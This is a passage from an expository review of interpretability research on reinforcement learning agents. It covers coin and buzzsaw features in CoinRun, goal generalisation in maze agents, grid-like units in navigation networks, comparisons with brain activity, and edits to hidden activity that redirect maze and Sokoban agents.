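Given the image, the second network requested help when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. Given the late layer's activity instead, it requested help near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. That may be too strong, because the second network learned from reward and may have missed information that was present but hard to use. A probe trained directly to detect coins would be a better test. Alternatively, earlier layers could detect coins and later layers could discard the information, which would fit both this result and the coin feature in the third convolutional layer.

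By comparison, the agent clearly relied on seeing buzzsaws to guide its behaviour. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible, the share of levels that the agent failed because of them rose from 0.37% to 32.20%.

### Simpler games and lower scores

A fall in score after a change to the game doesn't always reveal a shortcut, because the new game may be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoid this problem by making games easier. Their collection, HackAtari, contains over 200 variations of Atari games, made by overwriting values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Frostbite, another lines up the ice floes and keeps them still.

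Pong shows why a saliency map may not reveal a shortcut. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between their heights. Saliency maps for a trained DQN agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that watches the whole game. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. It had apparently been using the opponent's paddle to work out the ball's height.

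Hiding the opponent's paddle also produces a screen the agent has never seen, which could disrupt play by itself. HackAtari includes a more careful change that keeps the opponent on the screen but freezes it while the ball travels towards the agent. Each frame looks almost normal, and the ball is as easy to see as before, but the opponent's position no longer reveals where the ball is.

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people to play 15 games and one variation of each. People's scores rose clearly in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pacman. The agents' scores fell in most of the variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, although its average over a larger set of variations was still above human expert level.

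People had practised for at least 25 minutes before the variation and could keep learning during the 15 minutes they spent on it, whereas the agents' weights stayed fixed. This difference favours people, but the agents' failures are still informative, because an agent that had learned to cross when the road is clear should be able to cross when the cars are stationary.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but many still failed when the rules or movements changed. The best of these agents, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. An agent can therefore have separate representations of objects and still depend on an accidental relation between them.

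Changing the scene can also reveal that an agent's category is too broad. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that a Minecraft agent mistook a villager for a tree trunk and punched the villager to death when the villager wore brown clothes and stood still under green leaves. The agent's abstraction of a tree trunk included the colours but not the difference between a person and a tree.

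Such experiments are becoming easier to run. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents' attention during training with how well they play when Breakout's colours change, using ten agents for each of four algorithms. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari games from scratch, so that researchers can edit the rules directly instead of overwriting the game's memory.

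### Which part of a goal carries over

Removing an object can show whether an agent uses it, but not which of the object's properties matter. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In another maze, an agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. After training with few keys and many chests, it collected every key even when there were far more than it needed. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. It apparently pursued things that looked like keys, whether or not they were useful.

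Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Most agents trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

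The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The training had not required consistent preferences between these objects.

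Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. The objects, mazes and training differed, so neither result shows that agents in general prefer colour or shape. An agent trained on one object and then on another also continued to value features of the first, even when they played no part in the second task. An agent's goals therefore can't always be inferred from its latest task.

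Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences by adding a value for an object's colour to a value for its shape. For example, with invented values of 1 for red, 0.2 for black, 2 for a cross and 0.5 for a ring, a black cross scores 2.2 and a red ring 1.5, so the agent would choose the black cross about 67% of the time. A model that also allowed for interactions between features predicted no better, although it was more restricted in another respect. All the agents used the same kind of network and the same training algorithm, with only one run for each training history.

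### Different networks behind the same choices

Preferences that add up in this way don't show that the network represents colour and shape separately, even though they look compositional. As with the two codes for the Capture the Flag agent, one network might reuse parts and another might store every combination separately. If both give each object the same value, they make the same choices in every maze, so no test with those objects can distinguish them. A new combination of familiar parts is a harder test for the second network, but it could still pass if the new object resembles a stored one closely enough.

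Changing an object in the game also affects everything that depends on that object. Making buzzsaws invisible disrupts every unit that responds to them, so we can't tell from the rise in failures whether the agent relies on one detector or twenty. Similarly, an agent that is indifferent to the coin may still have a working coin detector that its policy ignores. To distinguish these possibilities, we need to measure the hidden activity in the altered game, or change that activity while keeping the game the same.

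## Units plotted by position in navigation agents, and comparisons with brains

Researchers know where a navigation agent is at every moment, so they can plot any unit's activity against the agent's location. Neuroscientists have long made the same plots for cells in rat brains. Some artificial networks contain units whose plots look very similar to those of rat cells, and many people took this as a sign that the networks had learned an abstract representation of space.

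### Making and scoring a position plot

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, made position plots, or rate maps, by dividing the floor of a simulated arena into a grid of 32 by 32 squares. For each square, they averaged a unit's activity over all the moments spent there.

Neuroscientists use such plots to define cell types. A place cell, in the hippocampus, is active when the animal is in one or a few places. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, is active at many places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles, so the six nearest neighbours of each place form a hexagon. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

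The grid score measures how close a plot is to such a lattice. A computer slides a copy of the plot over the original and calculates how well the two match at every shift. For a hexagonal lattice, this produces a second picture with six peaks around its centre, which looks the same after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. A common version of the score is

score = min(c₆₀, c₁₂₀) − max(c₃₀, c₉₀, c₁₅₀)

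where c₆₀ is the correlation between the second picture and a copy of it turned by 60 degrees. If c₆₀ and c₁₂₀ are 0.8 and 0.7, and the largest of the other three is 0.1, the score is 0.6. A square lattice looks the same after a turn of 90 degrees, so its score is negative.

A unit that responds to one place whichever way the agent faces would be abstract, because the views from a single spot can be completely different. But a rate map averages over these views, so it can hide whether a unit's response depends on direction. Suppose one unit always has an activity of 0.5 in a certain corner, and another has 1 there when the agent faces north and 0 when it faces south. If the agent faces each way equally often, the two maps match in that corner. A unit that detects a poster visible only from the corner could also look like a place cell, and moving the poster would help tell the two apart.

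### Supervision for the grids, reward for the actions

Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Banino and colleagues first trained a network to do this by supervised learning, without any reward. The network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. At every step, the researchers supplied the correct activity of a set of simulated place cells and head-direction cells (which respond to the direction an animal faces), and the network learned to reproduce it. After 15 seconds of movement, its position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

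The grid-like units were in a layer of 512 units just before the output. The researchers set a threshold for the grid score by shuffling the active patches within each unit's map and taking the score that only 5% of shuffled maps exceeded, which averaged 0.37. 129 units passed, compared with about 26 expected by chance. The share was similar in 100 retrained networks, averaging 23%. No grids appeared without dropout, a training technique that silenced a random half of the layer's units at each step.

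The researchers then built this network into a larger agent that searched for a hidden goal. Its parts learned in different ways:

| Part of the agent | Task | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision module | Estimate place-cell and head-direction activity from the image | Supervised |
| Grid network | Track position from movement, with occasional help from the vision module | Supervised |
| Policy network | Choose actions and estimate value | Reward |

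No gradients passed between these parts, so reward could affect the grid-like units only by changing where the agent went. Their presence is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning produces such units. Researchers can still use the agent to test whether a policy trained on reward uses them.

The policy network received the grid network's current activity and a stored copy of its activity from the last time the agent reached the goal. When Banino and colleagues replaced this copy with activity from a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled there. This shows that the policy used the stored activity as a destination, but that activity came from the whole layer, including units without grids.

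To test the grid-like units, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the stored copy. The agent scored 126.1 points per attempt when they silenced the most grid-like units, 152.5 when they chose units at random, and 151.7 when they silenced units with patchy maps but no grid. Each visit to the goal earned 10 points, so the agent made about 13 visits with the grid-like units silenced and about 15 in the other two cases. They suggest that the effect was mild because this agent had trained with part of the stored copy randomly silenced, so it had learned to cope with missing units. The result is evidence that the grid-like units mattered more than others, but not that their hexagonal pattern was the reason.

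The agent also took shortcuts. In one maze with five doors, only the door farthest from the direct route was open until the agent first reached the goal. All five doors then opened, and the agent tended to use those on more direct routes. It scored 124.1, compared with 60.9 for an agent that received true place-cell activity instead of the grid network's, and 59.7 for an ordinary agent. In another maze, the shortest corridors had been closed throughout training. When they opened, the agent used them, while the comparison agents kept using their old routes.

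Another comparison agent received the place and head-direction outputs that the same grid network calculates from the layer with the grids. It did substantially worse than the agent that received the layer's activity directly. However, the layer differs from the outputs in more than its grids, so this comparison also can't show that the grids caused the better performance.

### Which targets produce grids

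The supervised stage led to a long dispute about why the grids appeared. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete reported training more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the training algorithm and the format of the position output. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit with a grid score above 0.8. Even that count may be too high, because a single, non-repeating triangular patch can also score highly.

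The proportion of networks with grids depends on which settings the researchers chose to try, so comparing settings is more informative. Grids did not develop in networks that output position as coordinates, or in networks whose outputs were simple bumps, each highest at its own location and fading with distance. They appeared only when each output was also suppressed in a ring around its bump, and almost all of the networks that developed them used one particular formula for the ring. Even then, grids did not appear reliably, and whether they did could depend on the random numbers used in training.

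A one-dimensional example shows why the ring matters. Take a bump of height 1 and width 1, and subtract a bump of height 0.5 and width 2. We can describe the result as a sum of waves, in which the strength of the wave with frequency k is proportional to

exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96, which corresponds to a wave that repeats about every 6.5 units. Without the subtraction, the strength is exp(−k²/2), which is largest at k = 0, where there is no wave. The ring therefore favours a repeating pattern, and making both bumps twice as wide doubles the distance between repeats. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing of the networks' grids did grow with the width of the target bumps, so the researchers' choice of targets had in effect set the spacing.

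Real place cells don't have suppressed rings, and their active places vary in width and number from cell to cell. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets this variety, the networks tracked position just as well, but the grid patterns disappeared.

### Replies, and grids that do no work

*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) defends a link between path integration and grids, but also criticises the original network. The network's units scored no higher than maps of smoothed random noise, a tougher comparison than shuffled patches. Its activity usually froze outside the training arena.

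Their own networks have much more regular hexagonal grids. They attribute these grids to the waves in the targets and to a rule that activity can't be negative, which favours adding three waves at 60 degrees to one another. In all three architectures they tested, broad target bumps gave square lattices, bumps with rings gave irregular patterns, and rings combined with non-negative activity gave hexagons. One of these architectures doesn't do path integration, so the experiment supports the theory about targets better than the claim that path integration produces grids.

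The same group also replied directly to the 2022 criticism. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, the group argued that the grids persist when the width of the bumps changes, and that simple bumps can also produce lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, but grids often vanish over the wider range from 8 to 20 cm. They add that the new networks with simple bumps relied on heavy dropout and a high learning rate, and that reducing either removed the lattices without making the networks worse at tracking position.

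*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) found that lattices can also form in a network that navigates by vision and has no memory. A low learning rate and strict limits on the size of each update produced hexagonal lattices, and looser settings produced square ones. A hexagonal plot therefore isn't a reliable sign of any one task.

In a review of this research, Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, nevertheless conclude that path integration explains an important property of grid cells. Networks trained only to encode position often develop grids in two orientations, 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. Aligned, shifted copies make movement easy to calculate, because the same step has the same effect on the code everywhere:

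g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

Here g(x) is the activity at position x, and W(Δx) is a table of weights for the step Δx. For example, a code for position along a corridor might consist of two units with activity (cos 90°x, sin 90°x), where x is in metres. At x = 0 the activity is (1, 0). A step of one metre turns it by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), and another turns it to (−1, 0). The same table of weights works for every step of that length, wherever it starts. This is a form of compositionality, because the network can calculate the effect of a whole journey by reusing the rules for single steps. (After four metres the activity repeats, which is why a brain needs modules with different spacings.)

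A network can have grid units without using them for path integration, though. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which networks with a standard architecture tracked position using units active in parallel bands across the floor. These networks could still do path integration without their grid units. Each set of band units follows movement along one direction, and the bands apparently combine into grids because the training objective rewards grids. In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact impaired path integration. The same plotted pattern can therefore matter for path integration in the brain and be a by-product in an artificial network.

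### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) used only reward to train agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses without seeing or feeling the walls. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and direction relative to the start. Plotting a unit's activity by position would therefore reveal little, since position was already an input. Finding information about the walls in the agent's memory would be more interesting.

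The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never encountered. Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Even with an oracle to choose between left and right turns, the program scored lower than the agents on efficiency, measured as the success rate weighted by how close each route is to the shortest possible one.

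| Navigator | Reached the goal | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following program with oracle | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The agents needed a long memory. When the researchers rebuilt the memory from only the latest observation, success fell to nearly zero. Performance improved as they included more observations, until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. An agent might do worse with a shortened memory only because it never trained with one, so the researchers also trained agents with limited memories. Even with 256 steps of memory, these agents did not match the original performance.

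Varied training also mattered. An agent trained in one house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes and stopped following walls. It always succeeded in that house but never in a new one.

A probe predicted from the agent's memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy. With just 10 of the 3,072 units, it still reached 96%. On a t-SNE map of those 10 units, collisions formed one cluster, free forward steps formed another and turns formed two more. The units respond alike to collisions in different houses, which fits the definition of abstraction. This abstraction is fairly easy to learn, because a collision is a forward step that hardly changes the agent's position, and the position is in the input.

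A memory transplant provides better evidence for a map. One agent walked from a start to a target, and the researchers then copied its final memory into a second blind agent. With the transplant, the second agent did much better on the same journey, and on the way back, than without it. It also skipped detours that the first agent had made. The memory must therefore contain information about the layout that an agent can use to navigate, not only a record of the actions taken.

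Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory, and the plans were surprisingly detailed. This detail is evidence of a map only to the extent that it exceeds what a decoder could produce from typical house layouts alone. The memory tended to omit detours and keep what mattered for reaching the goal, as an abstraction should.

Agents that can see also encode information that a plot by location would average out. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed agents trained to reach either a point or a type of object. They found that the agents encoded which nearby locations they could reach, whether the target was visible and how far they had come from their start. Whether the way ahead is clear depends on the agent's direction as well as its position, so a rate map of a unit that detects this would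 combine activity from directions that are clear and directions that are blocked. Switching off certain single units changed the agents' behaviour dramatically, which is evidence that the agents use those units, something a plot cannot show.

### An Atari agent and human brains

Researchers have also compared agents with brains on tasks other than navigation. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned six people for 4.5 hours each while they played Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders. The researchers passed the frames these people saw through separately trained DQN agents, fitted weighted sums of the agents' hidden activity to the activity of each small region of the brain, and tested the predictions on other scans.

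DQN's hidden layers predicted brain activity along a pathway from visual areas to areas involved in movement. In all but one participant, they predicted it better than every alternative tested: the players' button presses, a simple summary of the pixels, a network trained to compress and rebuild frames, and a DQN trained on a different game. The last comparison suggests that training on the particular game improved the predictions. A DQN with random weights would be another useful comparison, since Norton's random filters made the positions of Pong's ball and paddles easy to read.

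Cross and colleagues also looked for abstraction directly. For every pair of Pong frames, they measured the difference in the agent's activity and the difference in the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles. The two had a correlation of 0.53 in the last convolutional layer, whereas pixel differences had a correlation of only 0.058 with the differences in position and speed. The later layers reflected the state of the game much better than the raw screen did.

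In Enduro, a driving game, the weather and time of day change the colours of the screen but not how the player should steer. Units in the last convolutional layer that carried less information about the weather were relatively better at predicting activity in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps link perception to action. This advantage was smaller in early visual areas. The result is evidence that the parietal cortex ignores irrelevant appearances. It is weaker evidence that the agent does, because most of the agent's units still carried information about such details, and Cross and colleagues note that DQN plays badly after unfamiliar visual changes, such as a change in contrast.

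In Space Invaders, they treated the number of remaining invaders as irrelevant because it hardly affected people's actions. But this number can affect how many points are still to come, so a DQN may need it to estimate value.

### Why a match with a brain is weak evidence of use

A network can predict brain activity well for reasons unrelated to any shared concept. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed this with networks that predicted recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did, despite having few grid units and unrealistic targets. They suspected that the networks simply offered more independent patterns to combine. To measure this, they used the participation ratio,

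(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues called this preliminary, but other groups found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

This objection applies less to the comparison in Cross and colleagues' study, because the DQN trained on another game had the same architecture and still predicted less. However, that network's activity may have varied less on unfamiliar frames, so measuring the ratio for both networks would help check this.

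Even a genuine match with brain activity doesn't show how the agent uses a feature. In Enduro, one of the units that best predicted brain activity detected cars and the sides of the road, and one of the worst predictors detected the score. In Pong and Enduro, units that predicted brain activity well also tended to predict the human players' actions, but this doesn't show that they influence the agent's actions. Silencing the car unit while the agent drives would directly test whether the agent uses it to steer.

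## Changing hidden activity to test what a unit does

A researcher can test whether an agent uses a unit by changing the unit's activity, keeping the game the same and watching what the agent does. This also tests labels that came from pictures. If a unit labelled "buzzsaw" detects buzzsaws and the agent relies on it, silencing the unit should make the agent run into buzzsaws without making the rest of its play worse.

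### Silencing, overwriting and rewiring

Ablation removes a unit's activity, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. If play gets worse in the way the unit's label predicts, the agent was probably relying on that activity. Activation editing sets the activity to a chosen value, such as the value the unit would have if the coin were on the left. If the agent then heads left, the activity is enough to steer it. Weight editing changes the connections between units, so a single edit applies to every frame.

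All of these methods can mislead. Suppose an agent jumps whenever either of two buzzsaw detectors is active. Silencing one detector changes nothing, even though the agent uses both, so an ablation with no effect doesn't show that a unit is unused. A large effect can also mislead. If a unit's activity normally stays between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they have never received, and the agent may play badly for that reason alone. Setting activity to very large values can cause the same problem. Researchers therefore make equally large changes to random units or directions for comparison, and check that the agent's other abilities still work.

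### Partly blinding the CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of their CoinRun agent to make it blind to buzzsaws. They had already found a buzzsaw direction in the third convolutional layer by factorising attributions. Call this direction v, a list of 32 numbers, one per channel. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of the activity that lies along v and keeps the rest (I is the matrix that changes nothing). For example, take a layer with three channels and v = (2, 1, 0). If the activity at some position is (3, 4, 5), the part along v is (4, 2, 0), and P leaves (−1, 2, 5).

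The researchers multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so the layer no longer received any activity along v. Because v was close to a single channel, this was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. They made a second edited agent the same way for enemies moving left, and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other causes |
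|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made the agent fail only at buzzsaws. This is strong evidence that the label was right and that the agent relied on the feature. The other edit had slightly less specific effects, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

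The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible added almost 32 percentage points of failures, while the edit added only about 12. The edited agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the top examples and attributions had not revealed. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit, but could not get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities.

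Both edits concern hazards. Removing the coin direction as well would help test what the coin feature does, which is disputed. If the feature affects only the value estimate, removing it should lower the estimate near coins, but the agent should still run to the end of the level.

### Channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes reaches it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

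In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the outcome after the researchers accounted for walking distance, so nearby cheese seems to attract the agent even when it is behind a wall.

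A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a map of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and picked out by eye 11 channels whose activity moved with it. They then ran the agent on one maze, replacing the activity of these channels with activity copied from another maze. If the channels matter only because they track the cheese, the copied activity should change the agent's choice only when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere and in 11% when it had been in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location. Copied activity has an advantage over invented values because the network really produces it.

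The researchers then overwrote a single number. When they set one of the 256 activations in one channel to 5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but they could not send it just anywhere. They measured their control by the probability of each step on the direct path to a target square, averaged as

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, the average probability per step was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over ten steps, that difference would double the chance of walking the whole path without a detour, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the researchers had again found only part of the mechanism.

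They also subtracted the layer's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect, possibly because the real cheese already produces as strong a response as the later layers can use.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. The channels may only encode where the cheese is, with later layers determining whether the agent goes there. That would explain why the agent sometimes ignores an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports a channel in the last convolutional layer whose total activity is high when the path to the cheese leads up. The total was above 35 in two of eight example mazes and at most 10.4 in the other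 six. The network may therefore turn the cheese's location into a direction before producing its output.

Maps from early layers alone can wrongly suggest that an agent does not detect the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined such maps in a maze agent from the same study. They found maps of walls and paths, and later of the agent's mouse, but none of the cheese. They suggested that the agent might have learned to ignore the cheese, or that deeper layers might detect it. The edits by Mini and colleagues favour the second explanation.

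An agent with several goals may not have a separate channel for each. The agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* has to collect blue, green and red keys and then a gem. In an open maze with one object in each of four arms, setting a layer's activity to zero in three arms sent the agent to the fourth every time, even though the walls had not moved. This still worked when the objects swapped places, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. These channels seem to mark places the agent has yet to visit, whichever object is there.

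The same study shows that it is possible to control an agent without understanding it. Normally the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. But it was hard to predict which number would lead the agent to which object.

### Reading and rewriting a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled room. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced an agent that plays Sokoban well without a built-in model of how moves change the board. It solves more levels when given extra computing time before its first move, which suggests that it works out moves in advance.

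The network has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels. It runs all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. Each channel is a map with one number for every square of the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in such an agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained two kinds of probe on the 32 activations at a single square. One predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever would. The other predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that received the board, so the agent's activity contains information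 about its future moves.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. From one tick to the next, the routes seem to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some change after running into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the predictions became more accurate with each tick.

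To check whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers also edited them. Each possible answer of a probe has its own list of 32 weights, w. To write an answer into a square, they added w to the activity g at that square:

g ← g + w

They built levels where the agent normally takes a short route but could also take a longer one. They then edited the agent's hidden activity, adding the vector for "never" at squares along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

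| Edited route | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often succeeded too, though their results varied widely from one set to another. Any disturbance along the short route may sometimes be enough to push the agent onto the only other route. The comparison is most convincing for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

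### Labelling single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) could read a similar agent's plan without probes because many individual channels each represent one direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "right" box channel means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and sorted them into groups.

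| Group | What high activity at a square means | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will move from here in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined path | A future move in one of several directions | 29 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | The agent's next move | 4 |
| Next action, spread over the board | The agent's next move, wherever the square is | 4 |
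| Objects | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The label for a box channel comes from what the agent does next. Looking at the boards that activate a channel most would be a poor way to find the box channels, because the square with the strongest activity may be empty floor that a box will cross many moves later. Those boards may have nothing visible in common at that square.

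Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push, and a short-term channel for that direction becomes active only after the earlier push is over.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier computation and let the network recalculate their activity from the latest observation. This removes memory but keeps the activity closer to normal than setting it to zero would. Erasing the 59 path channels (box, agent and combined) lowered the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

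They also rewrote activity to make the agent take a different action, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Direction from a box probe | 82.5% |
| Direction from an agent probe | 20.7% |

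The success rate of nearly 100% is the least surprising result, because the output layers take the next move from those channels. The results for box channels are more informative about the plan. Agent channels did worse because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one. Probes did worse than channels, probably because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

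The labels are still approximate. The researchers predicted each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.66 for box channels, 0.51 for agent channels and 0.48 for combined ones. The correlation for the 21 unlabelled channels was 0.40, not much lower than for the combined ones. Taufeeque and colleagues say the unlabelled channels are not very useful to the agent, but their tests never erased these channels without also erasing 16 others.

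### How the weights build a route

The path channels show what the plan is. The weights between them show how the network makes it. A kernel is the grid of weights from one channel to another, here 3 by 3, so it can pass activity only to neighbouring squares. The network builds a route as follows:

1. **Start.** Weights from the input create activity in the path channels around boxes, targets and the agent.
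2. **Extend.** A box pushed right ends up one square to the right, so a kernel within the "right" channel copies activity one square to the right. Another kernel copies activity to the left, which extends a route backward from a target.
3. **Turn.** A kernel from the "right" channel to the "down" channel also copies activity one square to the right, for a box that arrives there and then goes down. Its weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
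4. **Stop.** The input and the channels that mark objects add negative activity at walls, at targets and beside boxes. This cancels activity that would otherwise spill over.
5. **Prune.** When a route runs into a wall, the negative activity there spreads back along it through the same kernels and erases its last few squares. Another branch can then grow.
6. **Choose.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, and the strongest one remains.

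Suppose a box in row 1, column 1 has to reach a target in row 3, column 3. Starting from the box, the network marks "right" in columns 1 and 2 of row 1. Working backward from the target, it marks "down" in column 3, first in row 2 and then in row 1. A turn kernel links "right" in column 2 to "down" in column 3, which completes the route.

The agent channels then copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. They also compute a path for the agent to reach the box. The next-action channels select the move at the agent's current square and pass it to the output.

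Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other within two moves. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" box channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In another level, a route growing backward from the target hit a wall and retreated. When they made the negative activity at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this change in cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had weakened next to negative activity. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in short-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

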